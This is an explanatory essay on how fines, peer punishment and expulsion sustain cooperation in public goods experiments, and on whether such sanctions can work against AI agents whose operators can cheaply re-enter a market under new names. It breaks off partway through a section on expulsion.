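# Punishment and exclusion as ways to sustain cooperation, among people and among replaceable AI agents

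## What sanctions are, how they can work, and why identity matters

A sanction is any loss or harm that a person, group or authority imposes on a party for breaking a rule or norm. Human groups sustain cooperation by fining, shunning and expelling people who take without giving, and by warning others about them. Most of the evidence on how well sanctions work comes from studies of people, who have one body, find it hard to shed a bad reputation, and mind losing money and company. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as buying or selling on someone's behalf, may differ from them in all these ways. Whoever runs it can delete it, copy it or restart it under another name with almost no effort or expense.

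Suppose that an online market for data services catches an AI agent taking payment for work it never delivers, and closes the agent's account. Five minutes later, the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does) opens an account under a new name and starts an identical agent there. Whether the removal did more than briefly interrupt the cheating depends mostly on what the operator lost. If the old account had two years of good ratings, the operator has lost the customers those ratings brought in, and may hesitate before risking another removal. If the account was a week old, the operator has lost very little, and buyers who heard about the removal know only to avoid the old name, which is no longer in use.

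Companies already face versions of this problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The laboratories got access through resellers, whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The security company Snyk found the same tactic on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. After a malicious add-on was removed on 3 February 2026, Snyk found a variant under a slightly different name, with nearly 100 installations. Neither case involved an agent that a market had expelled for cheating its customers, but in both, a new account or name was enough to get around the ban or removal.

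### The problem that sanctions address

Sanctions matter most in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if all cooperate. Economists study social dilemmas with the public goods game, an experiment in which players choose how much of their money to put in a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used numbers that have since become standard. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

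20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total in the pot).

Each token put in the pot produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor, who could have kept the whole token. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the earnings are as follows.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |
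| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| None | – | 20 | 80 |

A free-rider is someone who takes a share of the common benefit without contributing. A lone free-rider in a group of cooperators earns 44 tokens instead of 32, and the other three players each earn 8 less. Free-riding earns a player 12 more tokens whatever the others do, so players who care only about their own money will contribute nothing, and all four will end up with 20 instead of 32.

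### Fines, peer punishment, exclusion, blacklists and deprovisioning

A fine is money that an authority takes from an offender. In peer punishment, one group member pays to reduce another's earnings. Exclusion removes a party from a group or from dealings with its members. A blacklist is a shared list of parties that others should not deal with. Deprovisioning, a term from computer administration, means withdrawing the accounts, credentials, permissions or computing resources that an agent uses to act.

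| Sanction | Who imposes it | What the offender loses | Who learns of it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | An authority able to collect it | Money | The offender, and the public if the authority publishes it | Yes, by refund |
| Peer punishment | Any member, at that member's own expense | Earnings | Often only the offender and the punisher | Hardly; the punisher's money has gone too |
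| Exclusion | The group, or whoever controls entry | Future gains from dealing with the group | The group's members | Yes, by readmission |
| Blacklisting | Whoever keeps the list, with everyone who heeds it | Dealings with all who consult the list | Its readers, sometimes without the offender's knowledge | In part; copies and memories outlast a deleted entry |
| Deprovisioning | Whoever issued the access | The means of acting at all | The issuer and the operator, seldom outsiders | Usually, by restoring access |

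These sanctions overlap in practice. Fehr and Gächter describe how, during the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops, expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel, all with no authority in charge. Formal bodies also use exclusion, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the World Bank, which debarred Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airports project. For AI agents, they propose degrees of exclusion, in which a platform might restrict a suspect agent to low-value dealings, remove it for a fixed period, or bar it permanently.

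Online markets have begun to exclude AI agents, though not always for misconduct. In November 2026, eBay started blocking some outside agents from browsing its listings (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*). Meta's agent Muse had been sending one user a daily digest of watches for sale, but it could no longer retrieve the listings. This was exclusion rather than full deprovisioning, because Muse lost access to eBay but could still act elsewhere.

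Who learns of a sanction affects what it can do. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, separate sanctions that the target is bound to notice, such as a fine, from those it may never notice, such as a neighbour's private decision to stop trusting it. An offender who does not know why business has dried up can hardly connect the loss with the offence. (Nardin and colleagues also count rewards for good behaviour as sanctions, a wider use of the word than the usual one.)

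### How a sanction can produce cooperation

Deterrence means preventing misconduct by making its expected cost exceed its gain. Let *G* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance that someone catches the offender, and *L* the loss that follows. A party that weighs only average earnings will comply if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Idowu and colleagues use the same idea to define sanctions as penalties meant to make the expected payoff of collusion lower than that of compliance. The condition assumes that the party deciding whether to cheat can estimate the risk and is neither unusually drawn to risk nor unusually averse to it.

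In the public goods game, *G* is 12. If detection is certain, any loss above 12 tokens deters free-riding. If the group catches one free-rider in two, the loss has to exceed 24, and if it catches one in four, 48. But a lone free-rider has only 44 tokens to lose in that round, so a penalty limited to one round's earnings cannot deter once the chance of detection falls below about 27%. Exclusion can impose a larger loss because it continues into later rounds. An expelled player who still receives 20 tokens a round, but no share of the pot, earns 12 less each round than a member of a fully cooperating group. An expulsion lasting more than four rounds would therefore deter even if the group catches only one free-rider in four. This assumes the player stays out. If the same player can return next round under a new name, *L* shrinks to whatever the return costs.

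Peer punishment adds the problem of who pays for it. In Fehr and Gächter's design, players see one another's contributions and can then assign punishment points. Each point reduces the target's earnings for the round by a tenth, and the first point costs the punisher one token. If three cooperators each assign one point to a lone free-rider, the free-rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, just below the 32 he would have earned by cooperating. If only two of them punish, he keeps 35.2 and still earns more than by cooperating. Leaving others to bear the cost of punishing is called second-order free-riding.

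*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which an AI agent can either serve customers honestly or cheat once and start again from a worse position. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if the future business it would lose, plus the cost of re-establishing itself and any financial penalty, is large enough relative to the immediate gain from cheating. A good reputation increases both the potential loss and the potential gain, because it brings in future customers but also leads present customers to entrust the agent with more money that it could steal.

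A sanction can deter the offender from doing it again or deter onlookers who see what happened, but only if they mind the prospect of loss. Incapacitation prevents misconduct by removing the ability to commit it, whether or not the party cares. Nardin and colleagues give the example of an energy broker whom a regulator suspends for 30 days from signing contracts. In the data market case, incapacitation stopped working at 12:05. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge, relies on incapacitation where agents keep no memory between tasks or where operators ignore warnings. Limiting how often such an agent may act slows the harm it does, even if the agent itself doesn't change.

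Exclusion can also work by grouping cooperators together. In two groups of four, each with two full contributors and two free-riders, each contributor earns 16 tokens and each free-rider 36. If the same eight people behave as before but the contributors form one group and the free-riders the other, each contributor earns 32 and each free-rider 20. The total is 208 tokens either way, so sorting alone creates no wealth, but it makes cooperators earn more than free-riders, which may in time lead more people to cooperate. Sorting depends on knowing who cooperates, and one use of reputation is to provide that information. Nardin and colleagues take from the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas a distinction between reputation as a sanction, which discourages a seller from cheating, and reputation as a signal, which helps buyers predict how a seller will behave and is useful even if no seller changes.

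Some sanctions correct the offender. In another example from Nardin and colleagues, a regulator might order an energy company to train its staff better. With an AI agent, the operator may have to make the correction, so *Deliberative Curation* treats a sanction partly as a notice to the operator that something needs fixing. That could work well for an honest mistake, such as a badly written instruction, but not when the operator meant the agent to cheat and so sees nothing to fix.

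A sanction can also show everyone else what the norm is. Nardin and colleagues describe work by Andrighetto and Villatoro, who compared a penalty alone with a penalty plus a message that a norm existed and the target ought to respect it. The penalty with the message produced more compliance. Other sellers on the data market may learn from the offender's removal that the market checks deliveries, even though the offender was back within minutes.

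People also punish because they think an offender deserves it. This helps explain why anyone punishes when doing so leaves them worse off, but desert concerns the past offence and is not in itself a way to produce cooperation.

### What an AI agent consists of, and three conditions for sanctioning one

An AI agent has a model (the trained network that produces text and decisions), written instructions, tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and usually a memory kept in files outside the model. These four parts determine how the agent behaves and make up its configuration. The agent also has an operator and needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. One running copy is an instance, and an operator can run thousands of instances of one configuration. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, point out that an operator can swap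 any of these parts while keeping the agent's public name, and can replace a punished agent with an identical instance in seconds. People disagree about which of the parts counts as "the agent".

Whether a sanction can work on such an assembly depends on whether the sanctioned party persists, whether the loss matters to whoever decides, and whether returning is hard. Deterrence needs all three conditions. Incapacitation can work even if nobody minds the loss, but it fails if returning is easy. Sorting requires that others can recognise a party they have met before, and correction requires that some part of the offender survives and retains what it learned. A sanction can show others the norm even if the offender meets none of these conditions.

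With people, we easily take for granted that identity persists. A seller's ratings are useful because the same seller will fill the next order. If an operator deletes the sanctioned instance of an AI agent, or keeps the name but changes the model behind it, the record no longer describes the agent doing the work.

A sanction can deter even if the party it falls on feels no pain, although Hu and colleagues hold that exclusion has to hurt the party that suffers it, and cite brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region also implicated in physical pain. Companies, for example, can be fined: several truck makers that had run a cartel received penalties totalling 2.93 billion euros from the European Commission in 2016. A company feels no pain, but its managers and owners can mind losing money, and they decide what it does next. An AI agent may also be indifferent to being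 removed, but removing it could still deter if its operator loses enough as a result.

Re-entry is the return of an excluded party under a new identity, and a cheap pseudonym is an identity that its holder can drop and replace with little or no loss. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters shifted. One way to deter re-entry is to impose dues, meaning that every newcomer accepts worse treatment until the others treat it as a member in good standing. Another is to single out known offenders. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that sanctioned operators might be allowed to create new agents only on probation, or not at all.

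A court can also issue an order against the operator directly. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, a judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems. Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order also barred the company from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. The judge put the order on hold for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. Because the order bound the company, using a new agent under a new name would also have breached it.

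## Paying to punish free-riders in the laboratory

Many groups have no court or other authority to call on, so a free-rider goes unpunished unless another member does the punishing at a personal loss. Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have studied this peer punishment by adding a second stage to the public goods game. In this stage, players see what each of the others gave and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. Nobody receives the money that the target loses.

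Researchers measure how much players contribute and how much they earn after subtracting what the punishers spent and what the targets lost. Contributions often rise while earnings fall, so the same experiment can be evidence for or against punishment, depending on which outcome one cares about.

### What a round of punishment costs

In many experiments, a player can spend one token to reduce another player's earnings by three. Suppose that three of four players contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than if he had also contributed all 20. Cancelling that gain costs the other three players 4 tokens in total, or about 1.33 each. If they spend a fifth token, he ends up with 29, which is 3 fewer than if he had contributed.

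| | Each cooperator earns | The free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The cooperators spend 4 tokens on punishing | 22.67 | 32 | 100 |
| The free-rider contributes in the next round | 32 | 32 | 128 |

Punishment cannot raise contributions in the same round, because everyone has already decided how much to contribute. At first it only destroys 16 tokens, the 12 that the free-rider loses and the 4 that the others spend. If he then starts contributing, the group earns 12 more tokens per round and more than makes up the loss after two rounds. If he keeps free-riding, or the game ends before then, the group does not recover the full 16 tokens.

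These figures depend heavily on the cost ratio. If each token spent removes only one from the target, cancelling the gain costs 12 tokens and destroys 24 in total. Roberts (2013) points out in *When Punishment Pays* that experimenters widely use the one-for-three ratio without justifying it. Outside the laboratory, the ratio may be closer to one for one when the target can hit back.

### The early experiments

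*An individualistic approach to institution formation* (2014) describes a 1986 experiment in which Yamagishi let Japanese participants in a social dilemma pay for a sanctioning system. People did pay, and cooperation rose. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups of North Americans and obtained the same main results. The North Americans trusted others more than the Japanese participants had, and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid towards sanctions, though he had expected that difference too.

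Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied a different social dilemma, the use of a common-pool resource. This is a shared resource, such as a fishery, in which whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. In the design described in Ostrom's *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002), eight players each had up to 25 tokens a round to invest in the shared resource or in an outside activity with a fixed return. The group did best with a total of 36 tokens in the resource, but self-interested players would be expected to put in 64. After ten rounds, players in some groups could pay a fee to fine another player. Other groups could talk, with or without the power to fine. The table gives each arrangement's average yield as a percentage of the best possible.

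| What the players could do | Yield before fees and fines | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines improved the players' use of the resource whether or not they could talk. But in groups that could not talk, fees and fines used up more than the improvement was worth, and the final yield fell from 21% to 9%. In groups that talked once, fines raised the final yield from 55% to 67%. Players who could not talk overused fines, and apparently fined those they suspected of fining them. The 90% in the last row comes only from groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative from the start.

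The players in these experiments stayed in the same groups and did not know when the game would end, so punishing someone could raise the punisher's later earnings. Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish even when it could not do so. They had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and told them how many rounds there would be. In the "stranger" sessions, a computer reshuffled the groups after every round, and in the "partner" sessions the groups stayed the same. Even partners could not build individual reputations, because the screen listed the others' contributions in random order. If players had cared only about money, nobody would have punished or contributed.

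| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Effect on earnings, first round | Effect on earnings, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 of 20 | 11.5 of 20 | about −40% | about +10% |
| Partners | 7.5 of 20 | 17.0 of 20 | about −40% | about +20% |

In the last round, 82.5% of the partners contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing when it was not. Earnings took longer to improve because players punished a lot early on, when the groups without punishment were still cooperating. Partners who could punish were earning more than those who could not by round four, but strangers took nine rounds to reach that point.

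Players mostly punished people who gave less than the group's average, and punished them more the further below it they fell. (*Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that in some other countries people punished high contributors as much as low ones.) Players who were punished for holding something back usually gave more in the next round. Among partners, 89% did, by 4.6 tokens on average, and among strangers, 78% did. Fehr and Gächter conclude that the players understood why others had punished them and how to avoid it.

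Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, published in 2002, used the one-for-three ratio. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* shows that contributions rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. Roberts notes, however, that punishment in this experiment lowered both individual and group earnings.

### Longer games and cheaper alternatives

If punishment costs most at the beginning, a longer game should make it more worthwhile. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that over 50 rounds, players who could punish earned a lot more than players who could not. They contributed more and needed to punish less, because the threat was usually enough. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* adds that this good behaviour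 broke down at the very end, when some players risked free-riding and others punished with impunity. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that the experiment restricted how players could punish. A long game with fewer restrictions might have worse results.

The 50-round experiment compared punishment with doing nothing. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) also compared it with an appeal to goodwill. After ten ordinary rounds, some groups of four gained the power to punish. In other groups, the experimenter read out a message urging players to contribute everything and explaining that they would all earn more if they did. Full cooperation would have earned each player one New Zealand dollar a round. In a 20-round game with fixed groups, players earned an average of 90 cents a round with the message, 65 cents with punishment and 68 cents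 with neither.

In a 30-round game, the difference almost disappeared. Fixed groups averaged 82 cents with the message and 80 with punishment, and in the last round the groups with punishment earned more, 75 cents to 62. The message worked immediately but its effect faded, while punishment started badly and improved over time. A group that expects to stay together long therefore has more reason to choose punishment than one that will soon break up.

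### When punishment helps and when it hurts

A 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, which statistically combined the results of earlier experiments, found that punishment increases cooperation. But an average over many experiments is a poor guide to whether punishment would leave a particular group better off. The experiments differ in procedures, participants and payoffs, often in ways that nobody recorded, and researchers may never have published some of the disappointing ones. Most experimenters also varied only one or two features of the game, so their results could not show how much each feature mattered compared with the others, or whether its effect depended on them.

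Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features of the game at once. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants recruited online. A preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), gives the details. Groups had 2 to 20 members, and games lasted 1 to 30 rounds. In some versions, players could chat, see one another's earnings, or pay to reward others as well as punish them. Each coin spent on punishment took one to four coins from the target. Every version with punishment was matched with an otherwise identical version without it.

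In the first wave of research, Alsobay and colleagues ran 320 versions, most of them just once, to cover as many combinations as possible. In the second, they ran 40 new versions (20 pairs) 8 to 12 times each, to measure the effects more precisely and to test predictions based on the first wave.

To compare such different games, they scored each group's earnings between two benchmarks:

normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

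A group scores 0 if it does no better than with no contributions at all, and 1 if it does as well as with full contributions and no punishment. In the four-player example above, these benchmarks are 80 and 128 tokens. The group with one unpunished free-rider earns 116 tokens and scores 0.75. When the others punish him, it earns 100 and scores 0.42, even though contributions are the same.

On average, punishment raised contributions and lowered efficiency. In the first wave, contributions rose from 73% to 80% of what players had, while efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74% to 82%, while efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop small enough that chance could explain it. The evidence that punishment makes people contribute more is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it leaves the average group worse off.

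The effect of punishment varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. To estimate this variation in the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues sorted the games into 20 clusters of similar versions. Efficiency fell by 44%, from 0.78 to 0.44, in the cluster where punishment did the most harm, and rose by 43%, from 0.56 to 0.80, in the cluster where it did the most good. In the second wave, which did not need clusters, the largest drop was again 44%, but the largest gain was only 29%.

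These percentages refer to the gains from cooperating, not to total earnings. In the four-player game, a fall in efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 would reduce total earnings by about 13%. Chance also exaggerates the range, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates tend to lie further apart than the true effects do. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that about a third of the variation reflects real differences between games. That is still enough that asking whether punishment works is of little use without specifying the kind of game.

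#### Predicting the effect

Someone deciding whether to introduce punishment would want to know in advance which kind of game they were in. Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the second. The models predicted each new game's group earnings with punishment from its 14 features and its group earnings without punishment. The best model, a regression that allowed each feature's effect to depend on the others, explained 53% of the variation in the results, relative to always guessing the first wave's average.

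They gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, six of whom had published research on public goods games. The academics' average predictions explained 2% of the variation and the public's 5%, so neither group did much better than the baseline, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. No individual beat the model. With only 20 games to predict, the size of the model's lead is uncertain, and the confidence interval for its lead over the academics just includes zero.

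To find out which features the model depended on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the test games and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on results with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Improves them |
| Money starts in the common pot, and players withdraw it | 18% | Improves them if players can withdraw any amount; worsens them if they must withdraw all or nothing |
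| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds improve them only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward one another | 4.6% | Improves them |
| Coins removed per coin spent on punishing | About zero | No clear effect |

Communication was about three times as important as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what everyone should contribute and what will happen to those who don't. They suggest these players can also coordinate their punishment, so that one free-rider does not get too much and another none. The experiment did not test these explanations. Some of the 60% may also arise because groups that talk tend to do better even without punishment. The model accounted for each group's earnings without punishment, but in the first wave it usually estimated them from a single game.

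The common-pool experiments are a useful check because they separate the effects of talking and fining. Fines lowered the final yield by 12 percentage points when players could not talk, and raised it by 12 when they had talked once. The same pattern appears in the new data, which come from a different dilemma more than thirty years later. In those data, longer games made punishment more effective only for players who could chat, which suggests why the 50-round result may not apply everywhere.

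The evidence on the cost ratio is harder to interpret. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit hold that punishment can raise net earnings only if punishers can inflict heavy losses cheaply, and the arithmetic of a single round supports this. Yet the ratio barely improved the model's predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the mechanics of punishment may matter less than the setting, or that the model may have missed a real effect. Both findings could also be right, since making punishment cheaper could help any given group but make much less difference than letting the group talk.

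### Why anyone pays to punish

All three cooperators in the four-player game benefit if the free-rider starts to contribute, but only those who punish pay for it. If one of them leaves the punishing to the other two, he keeps 24 tokens for the round and they keep 22 each. If all three leave it to the others, nobody punishes. Because of this second-order free-riding, many researchers regard punishment as a public good itself.

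Roberts argues that in many repeated games, punishing is in fact in the punisher's own interest. Let *p* be what a punisher spends and *q* what the target loses. Let *c* be the net cost to a player of contributing one token, and *b* what each of the others gains from it. Punishing pays if

(*q* / *c*) × *b* > *p*.

The fraction *q*/*c* is the number of extra tokens the target contributes over the remaining rounds because of the punishment. Roberts assumes that each token lost to punishment leads the target to accept one more token of net cost from contributing. In the four-player game, *c* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, so with a one-for-three ratio each token spent on punishing brings the punisher 2 tokens back. A cooperator who paid all 4 tokens alone would receive 8 after the free-rider contributed for one round. At one for one, the cooperator would pay 12 tokens and need two rounds of contributions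 to recover them.

The punisher would do better still if someone else paid to punish the free-rider. Roberts therefore expects a population to settle into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers, in which people punish when they think nobody else will. The argument holds only if the free-rider responds to punishment and enough rounds remain for the punisher to benefit.

Fehr and Gächter ran further sessions in which no two players ever met twice, so punishers could not gain from any later change in the behaviour of the people they punished. People still punished, even in the last round. Fehr and Gächter think the reason is anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs when the rest had given between 14 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their anger at 5.7 on average. When the rest had given only between 3 and 7 francs,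 the rating was 3.8. When the students imagined being the free-rider in the more generous group, they expected the others' anger to be 6.3.

*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports an experiment in which players learned about punishment only after a delay. The delay gave players less reason to punish in order to teach others a lesson, yet punishment increased slightly. Roberts accepts that emotions drive people to punish, but thinks humans developed those emotions because punishing was usually advantageous among people who kept meeting.

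Another answer is that groups with punishers prosper and displace groups without them. Baum and Richerson (2025) favour this explanation in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*. In their experiment, players who contributed nothing when few others punished earned the most, though always by a small margin, and that advantage could in time erode cooperation within a group. But the explanation requires punishment to raise a group's earnings, and Roberts objects that it lowered them in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment. The 50-round games fit the explanation better.

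A group could also punish members who fail to punish, but Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit observe that somebody then has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on. Punishers pay little once nearly everyone cooperates, because there are few people left to punish. This helps explain how punishment survives, but not how it starts when free-riders are common.

Groups can instead agree to share the cost of punishing, or appoint someone to punish on their behalf. Roberts objects to explanations that depend on agreement, because people who can agree to punish could simply agree to cooperate and would then not need punishment. But the common-pool experiments suggest that agreements to cooperate work better when players also agree on what to do about those who break them. According to Ostrom, players broke their agreements 25% of the time after talking once, 13% of the time when they could talk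 before every round, and only 4% of the time in groups that had also voted for fines.

### If punishing costs almost nothing

Software could make many of these answers unnecessary. When a program automatically deducts money from another agent's account, the punishment costs almost nothing to carry out, so a player who leaves it to others saves little.

Baum and Richerson came closest to testing this with people. They put students in groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 50 cents a round to a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared out. Anyone who chose to punish imposed a 10-cent fine on every low contributor. A lone free-rider earned 90 cents, while the others earned 40 each, so it took four punishers to reduce his earnings to the 50 cents everyone would have earned if all had contributed fully. Each group in a long series left written advice for the next.

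When punishing was free, nearly everyone did it, in group after group. When it cost one cent to impose a 10-cent fine, the number of punishers in one series fell to zero by the fourth group, before recovering to about five out of ten. Even this small cost was enough to make some people leave punishing to others. The comparison is weak because only one series had free punishment. Contributions in that series were high throughout, but the students could also exchange messages, so free punishment may not have been the reason. The study by Alsobay and colleagues did not test free punishment, since punishing in their games always cost at least one coin.

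When punishment is free, players may also punish too much. In the students' game, nine punishers would fine a lone free-rider 90 cents, when a little over 40 would have been enough to deter him. If punishers have to pay for each fine, the fifth has a reason to stop. Ostrom reports that players fined one another more when fining was cheaper. Cheap punishment also doesn't make it easier to find out who deserves it. In most laboratory games the experimenter shows everyone exactly what each player contributed, but in a market for AI agents, someone would first have to find out which agents had cheated.

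Lowering the price of punishment makes even less difference to the free-rider. In the four-player game, contributing is better for him only if he expects free-riding to bring a punishment of more than 12 tokens, whatever the punishers spend. A lower price also does little to reduce the group's loss. Punishment that cancels his gain destroys 16 tokens, and it would still destroy 12 if it were free for the punishers. The group recovers those tokens only if he changes his behaviour.

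In the laboratory, punished players usually changed their behavior. They were students who kept their earnings, remembered the previous round and would be playing the next one. An AI agent may have none of these reasons to respond. If its operator deletes it after each round, or never looks at what it earns, the other players could destroy 120 of its tokens, 12 in each of ten rounds, and might get no extra contributions. Researchers have begun to have language models play this laboratory game.

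## Expelling members and choosing partners

Exclusion cuts free-riders off from what the others produce, whereas peer punishment leaves them in the group, where they can keep free-riding if they accept the losses. Exclusion takes three main forms. A group can vote to expel a member, as clubs and professional bodies do. Individuals can refuse on their own to deal with someone, as buyers do when they stop ordering from an unreliable supplier. Cooperators can also leave free-riders behind by moving to another group, provided that group can refuse to let the free-riders in.

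### What an expelled member loses

In the four-player game, an expelled player who still receives his 20 tokens loses 12 tokens for each round outside, the same amount he gains by free-riding once. One round outside cancels that gain if expulsion is certain. If he has a 50% chance of escaping expulsion, the exclusion must last more than two rounds to deter him.

What he can earn elsewhere, his outside option, matters as much as the length of the exclusion. Let *V* be a member's earnings per round (32 if everyone cooperates), *O* an outsider's, *k* the number of rounds outside and *p* the chance of expulsion. Free-riding stops paying when

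*p* × *k* × (*V* − *O*) > 12.

| Earnings outside, per round | Loss per round outside | Rounds that cancel the gain if expulsion is certain | Rounds that cancel it if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 32 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row describes a player who can immediately join another group that cooperates just as well, or rejoin the same group under a new name.

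Membership is also worth less in a group that cooperates less. If one of the other three players free-rides, a contributor earns 24 tokens, only 4 more than an outsider. If two free-ride, he earns 16 and would be better off outside. The threat of expulsion therefore deters free-riding most in groups where nearly everyone contributes.

The threat of expulsion also weakens as the game nears its end, and it has no force in the last round. If nobody contributes in that round, members will earn 20 tokens, the same as outsiders, so players who care only about money have no reason to fear being expelled in the round before. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. In experiments, though, people have kept cooperating until very near the end.

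### Voting to expel

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put students in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a period, and every dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to each member of the group. After each period except the last, members saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a member, that member moved permanently to a second group, where players received only 5 dollars a period. Each member who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, or about one real cent.

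In a fully cooperating group, each member would earn 32 dollars a period, and a lone free-rider would earn 8 dollars more. A player expelled to a second group where nobody contributed would earn only 5 dollars. One period in the second group could therefore cost a player 27 dollars, more than three times the gain from free-riding.

When players could not vote to expel one another, they contributed 67% of what they had in the first period, 31% in the third and 8% in the last. When the same people could vote to expel one another, those still in the group contributed 83% in the first period and about 98% by the twelfth. Other students played the game with expulsion twice, and in periods 10 to 13 of their second game, every remaining member contributed everything. Average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without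 it.

Groups expelled few members, an average of 4.5 when they had just played without voting, 2.25 when they started with the expulsion game, and 1.25 when they played it a second time. Members could see how many votes each had received, so even votes that were too few to expel someone served as a warning, at no cost. Those who received votes tended to contribute more afterwards. Every expelled player was the lowest contributor, or the second lowest when the lowest was expelled too.

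Contributions dropped sharply in the last period, when members could no longer be voted out. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that the drop was much smaller in experiments where players could talk or where high contributors had ended up in groups together. They suggest that the threat of expulsion gave members less opportunity to learn to trust one another.

*Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2010) found that net earnings rose with expulsion even in smaller groups, which can't spare a member as easily as a group of 16 can. According to the 2005 preprint of the same title, 96 students in Bonn formed 16 groups of six and played ten periods with voting and ten without. Each student had 10 tokens a period, and every token put in the pot paid 0.6 tokens to each member. Three votes were enough to expel someone from a full group. An expelled player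 still received 10 tokens a period but took no further part, so each expulsion removed a sixth of what the original group could produce.

The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students, 16 of them in the first two periods. The remaining members contributed more than 80% of their tokens after the early periods. Even if expelled players are counted as contributing nothing, the average was still around 70%, whereas contributions declined sharply without voting. The evidence that the groups did better overall is weaker, because the net improvement in the preprint was significant only at the 7% level. Groups also expelled four people in the final period, when expulsion could no longer protect anyone or change anyone's behaviour. Those voters may have thought the free-riders deserved it.

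In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) found that many groups chose to allow exclusion even at a cost to themselves, and that contributions rose when they did.

### What expulsion costs the members who remain

Expelling a member can reduce the others' earnings a lot or not at all, depending on what he would have contributed and what happens to the pot when the group shrinks. The table shows what each of the other three players earns in the four-player game, assuming all three contribute everything.

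| Who leaves | If each token still pays 0.4 to every member | If the pot is still multiplied by 1.6 and split equally |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent free-rider | 24 before, 24 after | 24 before, 32 after |
| A reliable contributor | 32 before, 24 after | 32 before, 32 after |

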